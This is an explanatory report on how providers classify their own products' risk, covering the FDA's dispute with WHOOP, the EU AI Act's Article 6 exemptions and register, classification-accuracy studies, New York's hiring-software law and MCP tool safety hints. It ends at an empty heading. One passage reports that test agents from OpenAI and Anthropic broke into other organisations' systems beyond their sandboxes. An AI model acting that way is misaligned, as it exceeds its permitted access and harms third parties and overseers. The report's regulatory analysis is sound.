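In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose fitness tracker has a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as wellness information. The FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is so closely linked to diagnosing hypertension that the feature was a medical device whatever the company called it. WHOOP disagreed and kept the feature available.

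The FDA then relaxed its policy in January 2026. Its revised guidance allows some wearable products to estimate blood pressure as a wellness feature if they make no medical claims and meet other conditions. The stated purpose therefore matters even more now.

### Comparing the three defaults

| Default for a product that no specific rule covers | Errors it can catch | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Old EU rule for laboratory tests:** the maker certifies it | Few before sale, because outside assessors saw only 7% of tests | Low for makers, but buyers may get poor products |
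| **New EU rule for laboratory tests:** class B, with an outside check | More, because assessors see 84% of tests | A shortage of assessors and deadlines as late as 2029 |
| **US rule for new devices:** class III unless the FDA agrees to a lower class | Potentially any error in a new type of device, unless the maker avoids device status | A long and expensive review for the first maker, but less for later ones |

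There is no published count of the errors that these systems' defaults prevented, so the middle column shows what each could catch. As a rough calculation for the coronavirus tests, suppose an outside assessment had cost €50,000 per test and stopped all 26 poor ones. Assessing all 122 would have cost €6.1 million, or about €235,000 for each poor test stopped. That seems cheap if thousands of infected people would otherwise have relied on a false negative.

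The delay would have been a much bigger problem. If each assessment had taken a year, 96 adequate tests would have been unavailable for a year of the pandemic, along with the poor ones. Germany found the poor tests without this delay by running the same laboratory check on tests already on sale, and used the results to decide which ones its health system would pay for.

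## How does the EU AI Act let providers classify their own systems?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system decides whether it is high-risk, and nobody has to approve that decision before the system goes on sale. Systems for certain sensitive uses, including recruitment, are high-risk by default. To exempt one, the provider must determine that it meets one of four conditions, document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Apart from some regulated products, systems for all other uses are not high-risk by default, and their providers don't have to explain why.

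The rules for the sensitive uses don't apply yet, so no provider has had to make this judgement. The database therefore can't show how often providers get it wrong, but researchers have tested how well people apply the rules.

### Products that already need an outside check

The European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the Act's classification rules, lists two conditions that make an AI system high-risk through product safety law. The system must be a product that certain EU laws cover, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require an outside body to check the product before sale.

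This rule doesn't affect the hiring agent, which isn't part of a lift, a toy or a medical device, but it does affect Tandem Health's AI scribe. The rule would not have covered the scribe in class I, but the move to class IIa makes it high-risk under the AI Act too. A maker that picks too low a device class can therefore under-classify its product under both laws.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the rule on safety components. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a lift maker that adds software to shorten waiting times can truthfully say that its purpose is convenience, but the software is still a safety component if a fault could open the doors between floors.

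That safeguard depends on what could go wrong, so a provider can't avoid it just by describing the system's purpose carefully. But the provider is still the first to judge what could go wrong. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, expects some companies to present risky systems as tools for optimisation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other organisations, warns that the more the Act relies on how providers frame their systems, the less predictable its scope becomes.

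### Uses on the list

The other way into the high-risk tier is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the list covers the hiring agent.

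By default, the AI Act does not treat uses outside its list as high-risk. An agent that pays a company's suppliers without human approval is not on the list, even though a mistake could empty the company's bank account. The agent's autonomy and tools would both raise its score in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, but neither can put it in the Act's high-risk tier.

The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within its eight existing areas. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation. The EU's old lists of risky laboratory tests had the same weakness.

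### Four ways out

A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider can rely on this exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples in this table are invented:

| Condition | A hiring tool that could meet it |
|---|---|
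| **It performs a narrow procedural task** | It emails applicants to confirm that their application has arrived |
| **It improves the result of something a person has already done** | It corrects the grammar in a rejection letter that a recruiter wrote |
| **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it** | It tells a manager that one recruiter rejected far more applicants than usual last month |
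| **It performs a preparatory task for an assessment** | It translates CVs into the recruiter's language |

Some of the hiring agent's tasks would qualify, such as sending emails. But it also scores and ranks the applicants, and the recruiter does little more than click on its ranking. It would be hard to argue that the ranking doesn't materially influence the outcome.

Even if the vendor won that argument, its system would still be high-risk, because a listed system that profiles people always is. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Scoring a CV against a job description fits this definition well.

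The profiling rule helps regulators because it depends on what the software does with personal data. An inspector with a trial account could upload ten invented CVs and see whether the agent ranks them. To find out whether the agent "materially influences" decisions, the inspector would have to watch recruiters at work.

By contrast, all four conditions depend on what the provider intends the system to do. If the vendor's description leaves out the ranking, the hiring agent appears to perform procedural and preparatory tasks and not to profile anyone.

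### A presumption that the provider rebuts alone

Article 6 therefore contains three different defaults:

| System | Starting tier | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its use is not on the list** | Not high-risk | The EU adds the use to the list |
| **Its use is on the list, and it doesn't profile people** | High-risk | The provider concludes that the exemption applies |
| **Its use is on the list, and it profiles people** | High-risk | Nothing, unless the provider changes the system or its purpose |

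The middle row describes a rebuttable presumption, but a much weaker one than the American rule for new medical devices. The maker of a new device has to convince the FDA to rebut the presumption, but an AI provider can rebut it with its own assessment.

A provider saves money when it classifies its own system as not high-risk, so providers may well misclassify more high-risk systems this way than a regulator would.

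The European Commission may later add a condition for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems are harmless. It must delete a condition if there is such evidence that the deletion is needed to protect people. Evidence that a condition is too broad would have to come from the exempted systems, so authorities need to know which systems those are.

### The dispute over the register

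A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale and show the document to an authority on request. Article 6 does not specify what the assessment must contain. The provider must also register the system in the EU database under Article 49.

The Commission tried to abolish this registration in a proposal published on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden on companies because exempted systems by definition pose no significant risk. Companies would still have had to keep their written assessments, and authorities could still have asked to see them.

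EDRi replied that authorities can't ask for a document if they don't know it exists. Without registration, authorities might not have known which providers had exempted themselves, and the public would have had no meaningful way to find out. The Commission's argument that exempted systems are low-risk by definition also depends on providers applying the definition correctly, and the register is there partly to help people check that.

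The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the registration but shortened the form. The final regulation describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", while calling for requirements that are simpler and more proportionate. It deletes two of the nine items that a provider had to enter. This table compares the main items, using the annex in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the deletions in the regulation:

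| Information in the database | High-risk system | Exempted system, original Act | Exempted system, amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider, product name and intended purpose** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Data it uses and how it works** | Yes | No | No |
| **Instructions for use** | Usually | No | No |
| **Which of the four conditions applies** | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
| **Summary of the reasons for the exemption** | Not relevant | Yes | No |
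| **Countries where it is available** | Yes | Yes | No |

In its paper, EDRi objects that the public entry no longer includes the provider's reasons for exempting itself. This is mostly right, though the provider still has to name the condition it relies on. A reader of the hiring agent's entry could see that the vendor claims it performs a "preparatory task", but not why the vendor considers ranking 300 people preparatory.

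The amendment seems to save companies little work. A provider still has to write the full assessment and is spared only a short summary of it and a list of the countries where the system is sold. Authorities lose more, because inspectors in Portugal, for example, can no longer use the database to find exempted hiring tools on sale there, and they have to request each provider's assessment to learn why it considers its tool exempt.

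On 27 July the AI Act dropped a requirement that would have made providers publish a summary of their reasons when they chose the milder tier. But in the same month, EU chemicals law began requiring companies to give reasons for a milder classification.

### How an authority can overturn the classification

Under Article 80, a national authority must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to believe the system is high-risk. The authority applies the conditions in Article 6 and the Commission's guidelines. If it decides that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

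Under Article 80, the provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system in order to avoid the requirements. A vendor that sincerely thought its ranking tool was preparatory can therefore correct the mistake without a fine. To fine a vendor that knew better, the authority has to show why the vendor chose the lower tier, which would take evidence beyond the form itself, such as an internal email.

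A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false, incomplete or misleading answers. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower amount in each case, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. If the vendor of the hiring agent is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fines are €600,000 and €200,000. Whether these fines deter providers depends on how likely they are to be caught.

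The 2026 amendment gives some of this work to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. A national authority remains in charge of the hiring agent if its vendor buys the model from another company, but the AI Office takes over if the model's developer sells the agent itself. The office can inspect premises in the EU, demand access to the system and order the company to keep its data.

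The AI Office can begin with a simple request for information. A company may ignore the request without penalty, but the office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the office issues a formal decision instead, the company has to answer, and the office can impose daily penalties until it does. A company with something to hide therefore has a reason to wait for the formal decision.

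An authority also needs a reason to investigate. The AI Office has set up online tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A rejected job applicant may not know that an agent ranked the CVs, so an employee of the vendor is probably a better source.

The biggest gap concerns companies that never use the exemption. Providers that claim it must register, but a vendor that believes its product is not on the list at all, because it considers the product a general office assistant, does not have to document that belief or register anything. Authorities can still investigate the product under their ordinary powers, but they will not find it in the register.

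### When the vendor's documents disagree

A system's classification depends heavily on its intended purpose. Both manuals and sales statements help define that purpose, so a provider can't set it with one careful sentence on a form if its salespeople promise something else.

The Commission had to publish final guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it released only a draft, in May, and has not finalised it. The draft requires vendors of general-purpose products to exclude high-risk uses *consistently*, so terms of service that prohibit use in recruitment would do little to keep an assistant out of the high-risk category if the vendor's product video shows it choosing between applicants.

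The draft's approach to linked components matters especially for agents, which do much of their work through separate tools. It would be hard to apply if a customer connected one company's "email assistant" to another's "document scorer", because the two companies might not know about each other.

A customer can also change a system's purpose. If a vendor properly excludes recruitment but the supermarket chain sets up the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on a provider's duties. The original vendor would normally have to give the chain technical documents, describe known faults and provide access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

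This encourages vendors to include disclaimers stating what their products are not for, which is useful information. But if a customer such as a supermarket chain ignores the disclaimer, it takes on the duties without being able to see inside the product, and the vendor has no obligation to help even though it has that access.

The amending regulation mentions agents only once, listing "agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in the codes for bodies that certify AI systems. The code helps show which bodies are competent to assess an agent but doesn't affect the agent's risk tier.

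### Later deadlines and older systems

The high-risk rules for listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The main justification was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

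A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Under the regulation's preamble, this exemption covers every copy of the same type and model if the company lawfully sold or deployed at least one copy before the rules start. If the vendor sells its hiring agent to a single customer in November 2027, it can sell the same version to hundreds of others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

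EDRi objects that this rewards companies for rushing products to market before the deadline. Frequent updates may limit the effect, since adding new tools or replacing the model might change the design enough for a vendor to lose the protection. But the vendor is also the first to judge whether a change is significant, so "no significant change since 2027" is another self-declared attribute. An outsider who never saw the 2027 version would struggle to check it.

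### Research as a declared attribute

An AI company can also stay outside the Act by declaring that its work is research. The Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

The exemption for research and testing has a good purpose, because developers need to test a system before they know how risky it is. But it depends on facts that the developer knows best, such as whether research is the only purpose and whether a test environment is really closed. A company also gains more from the exemption than from a low risk tier, because the Act doesn't apply to exempt systems at all.

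This became a practical question after agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent both companies formal questions (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

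The Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fines could reach 3% of annual sales.

These inquiries concern the Act's separate rules for powerful general-purpose models, so they will not decide what counts as high-risk under Article 6. Their outcome could still show how far a company can rely on its own description of a test. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view because it requires developers of the most powerful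 models on the EU market to assess and reduce serious risks from both development and use.

The exception for real-world testing is harder to apply because both companies thought their test environments were more closed than they were. If the exemption depends on the intended setting, a company keeps it even when it is wrong about its own sandbox. If it depends on the actual setting, a single misconfigured connection can turn exempt research into regulated testing without the company noticing. The second reading would give developers a stronger reason to check that a test environment is closed before relying on the exemption.

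## How accurately do organisations classify their own AI systems?

No published study has measured how often organisations put their own AI systems in too low a tier. The nearest figure comes from an experiment in which 16 people classified clear-cut examples correctly about two-thirds of the time. New York City has a law on hiring software, and state auditors found 17 possible violations of it at companies where the city had found one.

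Researchers and auditors have measured accuracy, agreement and compliance. Accuracy is how well people's answers match a label that experts or the law treat as correct. Agreement is how often different people give the same system the same tier, which can be measured without a correct answer. Compliance is whether companies did what a law requires, as judged by an auditor.

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy and agreement, and the New York audit measured compliance. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), a larger study of 78 people at an industrial company, recorded which questions people struggled with and how confident they felt, but did not measure accuracy, agreement or compliance.

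### Right about two-thirds of the time

Hanif and colleagues recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of whom had a legal background. The participants sorted eight AI systems into the four tiers of the draft AI Act: prohibited, high risk, limited risk (mainly a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI) and minimal risk. Four of the systems, such as a spam filter, were clear cases because the draft covered them. The other four, such as software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, were cases that earlier writers had called difficult.

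Each participant classified four systems using only the legal text. They then classified the other four using a decision tree, which asks up to 12 questions and ends at a tier. The researchers scored accuracy only for the clear systems:

| | Legal text only | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers, clear systems** | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |
| **Agreement, clear systems** | 0.32 | 0.44 |
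| **Agreement, difficult systems** | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The decision tree therefore added only two correct answers. Even that gain could be due to practice, because everyone used the tree second. *Tough Decisions?*, an earlier report on the experiment by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, acknowledges that participants learned as they went along. Without the tree, lawyers did somewhat better than the other participants, getting 10 of 14 answers correct compared with 11 of 18.

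Researchers usually want an agreement score of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and none of these scores comes close. For the difficult systems, the decision tree lowered agreement almost to 0, the level expected by chance. Its first question is whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights, and people who answered it differently went down different branches.

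Participants both underestimated and overestimated risk. Nearly half of those who used the tree put software that recognises patients' emotions in the limited-risk tier because they reasoned that it would help patients, but the correct answer was high risk. Some participants thought the software for predicting reoffending was prohibited, when its label was high risk, and several people with expertise in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

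These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the final Act changed the rules that participants were applying. The participants also classified other people's systems from one-sentence descriptions and had nothing to gain from a low tier. A company knows its own product much better, which should make its classification more accurate, but it also saves money if the tier is low.

### Half of them felt confident

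Schnitzer and colleagues tested a similar tool, based on the final Act, at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Eleven employees each classified a real system from their own work while researchers watched. One system looked for fights in video from train carriages, and another controlled heating and ventilation in buildings. Ten of the 11 later completed a questionnaire, and half of those who answered the question about confidence agreed that they felt confident using the tool on their own.

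Another 67 employees then used the tool without an observer, and 21 of them said they had trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether EU product law covers the system and requires an outside check. To answer it, an employee may need to know the scope and procedures of 20 laws.

Some employees also could not tell whether their software was an "AI system", which matters because software that isn't one falls outside the Act. Others were unsure what counted as "direct interaction" with people or as "synthetically generated content", two terms that decide whether a company has transparency duties.

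"Safety component" is especially easy to get wrong because the AI Act and EU machinery law define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition may apply it without noticing the difference. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study based on 15 interviews and a workshop, reports a similar mismatch in the car industry. BMW told the researchers that the Act's definition is relatively broad and may cover more components than vehicle approval rules do. Someone who used the narrower definition would put some components in too low a tier. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the Act's definition, so this gap may now be smaller.

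Other misunderstandings raise a system's tier. When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, several employees considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. An employee who makes this mistake could label an ordinary camera system as prohibited.

Employees found classification harder when a system was unfinished or had many functions. AI agents are likely to pose this problem too, since customers can give the same agent new tools and tasks.

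The researchers did not compare the 67 employees' answers with an expert's, so the share who chose the right tier is unknown. They saw several misclassifications in the observed group but don't report how many. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, because an engineer who applies the wrong definition of "safety component" may still feel certain of the answer.

Employees who were unsure sometimes answered anyway. The tool offered contact details for an expert, but only six of the 67 opened them, even though users rated access to an expert as very helpful. A regulator could add a "not sure" box to its form and apply its default to those answers, which would otherwise look the same as confident ones.

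### How many systems belong in the high tier?

Outsiders can also classify many products themselves and calculate the share that is high-risk. appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, has done this twice. Its first study, from 2023, used a draft of the Act. According to Hanif and colleagues, it found that the risk tier of about 40% of corporate AI systems might be unclear.

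The newer study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final Act to 628 German startups. It had three steps:

1. A language model with web search collected public descriptions of the startups' products and found 2,451 uses of AI.
2. Five language models classified each use, and the majority decided.
3. Two human reviewers checked the results and overruled the models where they disagreed.

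Each startup then received the tier of its riskiest use. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties, 270 (48.3%) were low-risk, and none had a prohibited system.

The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15%, but the institute counted companies, whereas the Commission's estimate was for AI applications. The average startup had about four uses of AI. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. Some startups probably have more than one, so the true share is likely to be higher.

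The reviewers also ignored the four exemptions in Article 6, so some of the 142 startups may not actually be high-risk. On the other hand, the descriptions came from public sources such as the startups' own websites, which may leave out sensitive uses. This might help explain why only 14 of the 111 startups that build generative AI (12.6%) were high-risk, half the share for all startups. These startups may also sell less risky products.

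The unclear group was much smaller than in 2023, but the two studies looked at different companies under different versions of the law. Many products remain hard to classify because their risk tier depends on how customers use them. Shift-planning software, for example, may be low-risk if it relies only on expected shopper numbers, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A supermarket chain could make it high-risk by connecting the software to its staff records.

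A high-risk classification is expensive for a startup. The institute cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the Act for one high-risk product.

### Language models tend to choose too high a tier

appliedAI's study also provides some evidence on how well language models classify products. The models and the human reviewers agreed on 501 of the 559 startups (89.6%). When the reviewers overruled the models, they lowered the tier for 57 startups and raised it for only one. In 49 of these cases, the models had chosen high risk and the reviewers chose low risk.

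The models did not miss any startup that the reviewers considered high-risk. However, the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them. A mistake shared by the models and the reviewers would count as a correct answer in this comparison.

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, ran a test without human reviewers. They had one language model invent 339 AI systems, each written to fit a particular tier. A second model, Mistral Small 3.2, then looked up relevant articles of the Act and chose a tier for each system:

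| Intended tier | Invented systems | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | 70 | 89% |
| **High risk** | 86 | 88% |
| **Limited risk** | 84 | 88% |
| **Minimal risk** | 99 | 29% |

The model put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems in too high a tier, and these cases make up roughly 70% of its errors. Davvetas and colleagues say this happened because the Act doesn't clearly separate limited from minimal risk. Their setup was a simple demonstration, and a stronger model might do much better.

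The "correct" answers in this benchmark are also uncertain, because they come from the instructions given to the first model, not from lawyers. For example, Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that an invented system that manipulates social media to influence how people vote could be either high-risk or prohibited.

A tool that overestimates risk could still help a regulator decide which products to inspect. In appliedAI's study, the models flagged 197 startups as high-risk, and the reviewers agreed about 142 of them, or 72%. An inspector who started with the flagged startups would waste some time but would find far more high-risk products than one who chose at random.

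This works only if the descriptions are honest. One of the invented systems plays hidden audio that nudges shoppers, without their knowledge, to buy high-margin products. Any model should detect that, but a real vendor would probably call the product "in-store audio marketing". The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply the rules to an honest description, much as chemical inspectors checked classifications against the ingredients companies had declared.

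### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer can properly consider itself exempt if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions, according to *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* by the law firm Fisher Phillips. If the supermarket chain had a branch in New York, it could say that its recruiter makes every decision and publish nothing. The bulk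 approvals would make that claim doubtful, but job applicants would not know about them.

*Null Compliance* (2024) looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. These low numbers are hard to interpret. An employer that posted no audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool or have decided that its tool isn't covered.

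The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers use a tool that the law covers. If all 18 audits come from employers that do, the rate is 90% if there are 20 such employers and 9% if there are 200. A researcher could not tell from the employers' websites which figure is closer to the true rate.

Employers may have other reasons for not publishing an audit. Many don't record applicants' race and gender, which an auditor needs to test for bias. Some stopped using the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Those employers lower the number of audits without misclassifying anything.

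### Seventeen possible violations instead of one

In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's Comptroller, published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's employer guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

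The 17 instances are only potential violations, and one company can account for several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies (53%) misclassified their tools. Some may also involve a company that knew the law applied but didn't provide a required notice. Still, the auditors found 17 instances where the regulator found one, which suggests that a low number of violations can mean that the regulator didn't look carefully.

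DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints. The Comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. In effect, the city treats an employer that publishes nothing as if the law didn't cover it, unless someone complains.

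The city may find more violations in future. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The warning covers all the department's work, not just hiring software. If the city finds more violations in 2027, better inspections could explain the increase even if employers behave as before.

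New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI systems, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A follow-up audit by State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An agency doesn't lose customers when it reports a risky tool, so commercial pressure can't be the only reason for incomplete reports. The city replied that its March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, but that could mean better reporting, more tools or both.

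### Why a low count proves little

Similar numbers will soon be available for the whole EU. After the high-risk rules start in December 2027, people will probably compare the number of high-risk systems in the EU database with estimates such as appliedAI's. Suppose only 8% of German startups register a high-risk system, compared with the 25% that appliedAI's reviewers found. Under-classification could explain the difference, but so could several other things:

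- Some startups qualify for an exemption that the reviewers didn't consider.
- Some sold their product before the rules started and have not changed it significantly since.
- Some belong in the high tier because of product safety law, whose rules start later.
- Some removed the risky feature or left the market.

Hacker and colleagues found evidence for the last explanation. Some companies they interviewed deliberately limited or avoided high-risk uses, even when this meant losing business.

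The same interviews give reasons to suspect under-classification. Companies said they could not tell where limited risk ends and high risk begins. Civil society groups worried that the vague exemptions would let companies opt out of the high tier. Some firms were putting off full compliance until there were authorities to enforce the Act. These are opinions and reports from a small group, some about competitors, so they are better evidence of companies' motives than of how often they misclassify their systems.

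It can be unclear whether software counts as a medical device. One health software company sells a tool that writes medical letters, and does not consider it a medical device because it only supports documentation. The company may be right, but when Swedish inspectors examined Tandem Health's AI scribe, they decided that its notes mattered for patients' later care, so supporting only documentation doesn't settle whether a tool is a medical device.

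To estimate under-classification, a regulator would have to examine a random sample of the systems that companies placed in the low tier or never declared. Suppose there are 1,000 AI products on a market and companies correctly declare 80 of them high-risk. The regulator examines a random 100 of the other 920 and finds that six belong in the high tier. That suggests about 55 under-classified products among the 920.

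Of about 135 high-risk products on the market, 55 (41%) would be in the wrong tier. This is easy to miss if the regulator reports only that 94% of the low-tier labels were correct. With a sample of only 100, the true share of high-risk products in the wrong tier could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%, so the regulator would need to examine several hundred products for a precise answer.

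## What do the labels on agents' tools show about the two defaults?

Developers of the tools that AI agents use can label each tool as safe or dangerous. The main standard for such tools has a precautionary default, which treats a tool without a label as dangerous. Most programs that run agents do not apply this default, and they let unlabelled tools run without asking anyone.

A study of 25 applications estimated that if they did apply it, far fewer dangerous tools would run without a person's approval, but the applications would also ask for approval to run most of the harmless tools in the study. People who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

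### Four hints and what a blank means

The standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. It connects hosts to servers. A host, such as a chat application or a coding assistant, runs the agent and passes its requests to a server. The server offers tools for tasks such as deleting a customer record or sending an email. Any host can connect to any server, so their developers may not know of each other.

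A server's developer can attach four optional hints to each tool:

| Hint | What it claims | Meaning of a blank |
|---|---|---|
| **Read-only** | The tool changes nothing | It may change things |
| **Destructive** | The tool may delete or overwrite things, and not just add to them | It may be destructive |
| **Idempotent** | Repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it may not be safe |
| **Open-world** | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | It may reach the outside world |

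A host can use the hints to decide whether to ask the user before a tool runs. According to a blog post by the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, the people who designed the hints argued about whether this could work. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a hint it could not trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, thought hosts should ignore every hint from an untrusted server.

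As a compromise, MCP requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but lets each host decide which servers to trust. So on paper, MCP is precautionary about unverified hints as well as missing ones.

The standard is less strict about what a host does next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call ("SHOULD"), whereas the rule about untrusted hints is a requirement ("MUST").

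Hints also describe one tool at a time, although the risk depends on the whole deployment. A tool that searches emails is fairly safe alone but much more dangerous if the same agent can also read web pages written by strangers and send them messages. A Model Context Protocol (2026) working group is discussing richer hints, including some that could change from one call to the next.

### Who fills in the hints

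Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a census of hints on 27 July 2026 for *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They contacted all 9,234 servers in the official MCP registry that had an internet address, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

One publisher accounted for much of the labelling. It supplied 45.0% of the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Overall, 74.0% of tools had at least one hint, but without that publisher, 47.2% of the remaining tools had none.

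The destructive hint was even less informative than these figures suggest. It is irrelevant for read-only tools, which cannot destroy anything. Developers had set it on 65.8% of tools, but they had also marked most of those tools read-only. Only 12.9% of all tools had a relevant destructive hint, and developers had marked 3.1% as destructive.

About three-quarters of the meaningful hints are therefore "not destructive". That share doesn't show that the hints were wrong, because a developer has little reason to declare a tool destructive when leaving the hint blank means the same thing.

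A hint can also be filled in without anyone thinking about the tool. ToolUniverse, a software library from a Harvard laboratory, labels every tool "read-only" and "not destructive" unless someone overrides those values. According to a comment in its code, most of its tools only query databases, so the labels are probably right for most of them. The library makes an exception for tools that run Python code, which it labels destructive. Tools that combine other tools lose the "read-only" label but keep "not destructive".

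Suppose a contributor adds a tool that deletes old records and leaves the hints blank. MCP's own rule would treat the tool as destructive, but the library's permissive default falsely labels it "read-only" before any host sees it. The host can't distinguish this label from one a careful developer chose, and a precautionary default for blanks doesn't apply because the hints are no longer blank.

Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what developers intended. Some developers clearly did consider their tools one by one, because hints differed between tools on 76.7% of the servers that had several tools and used hints.

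The census left out servers that people install on their own computers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 of these at random and could start 195, which offered 2,766 tools. Of those tools, 58.8% had no hints. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so a regulator that looked only at well-known products would overestimate how common labelling is.

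Afsar also found that developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none of them. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints. A missing hint is therefore evidence about the developer's habits but very weak evidence about the tool.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). Across the counts, the share of labelled tools ranges from under a fifth to about three-quarters, depending mainly on how researchers choose the sample.

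### What hosts do with a blank

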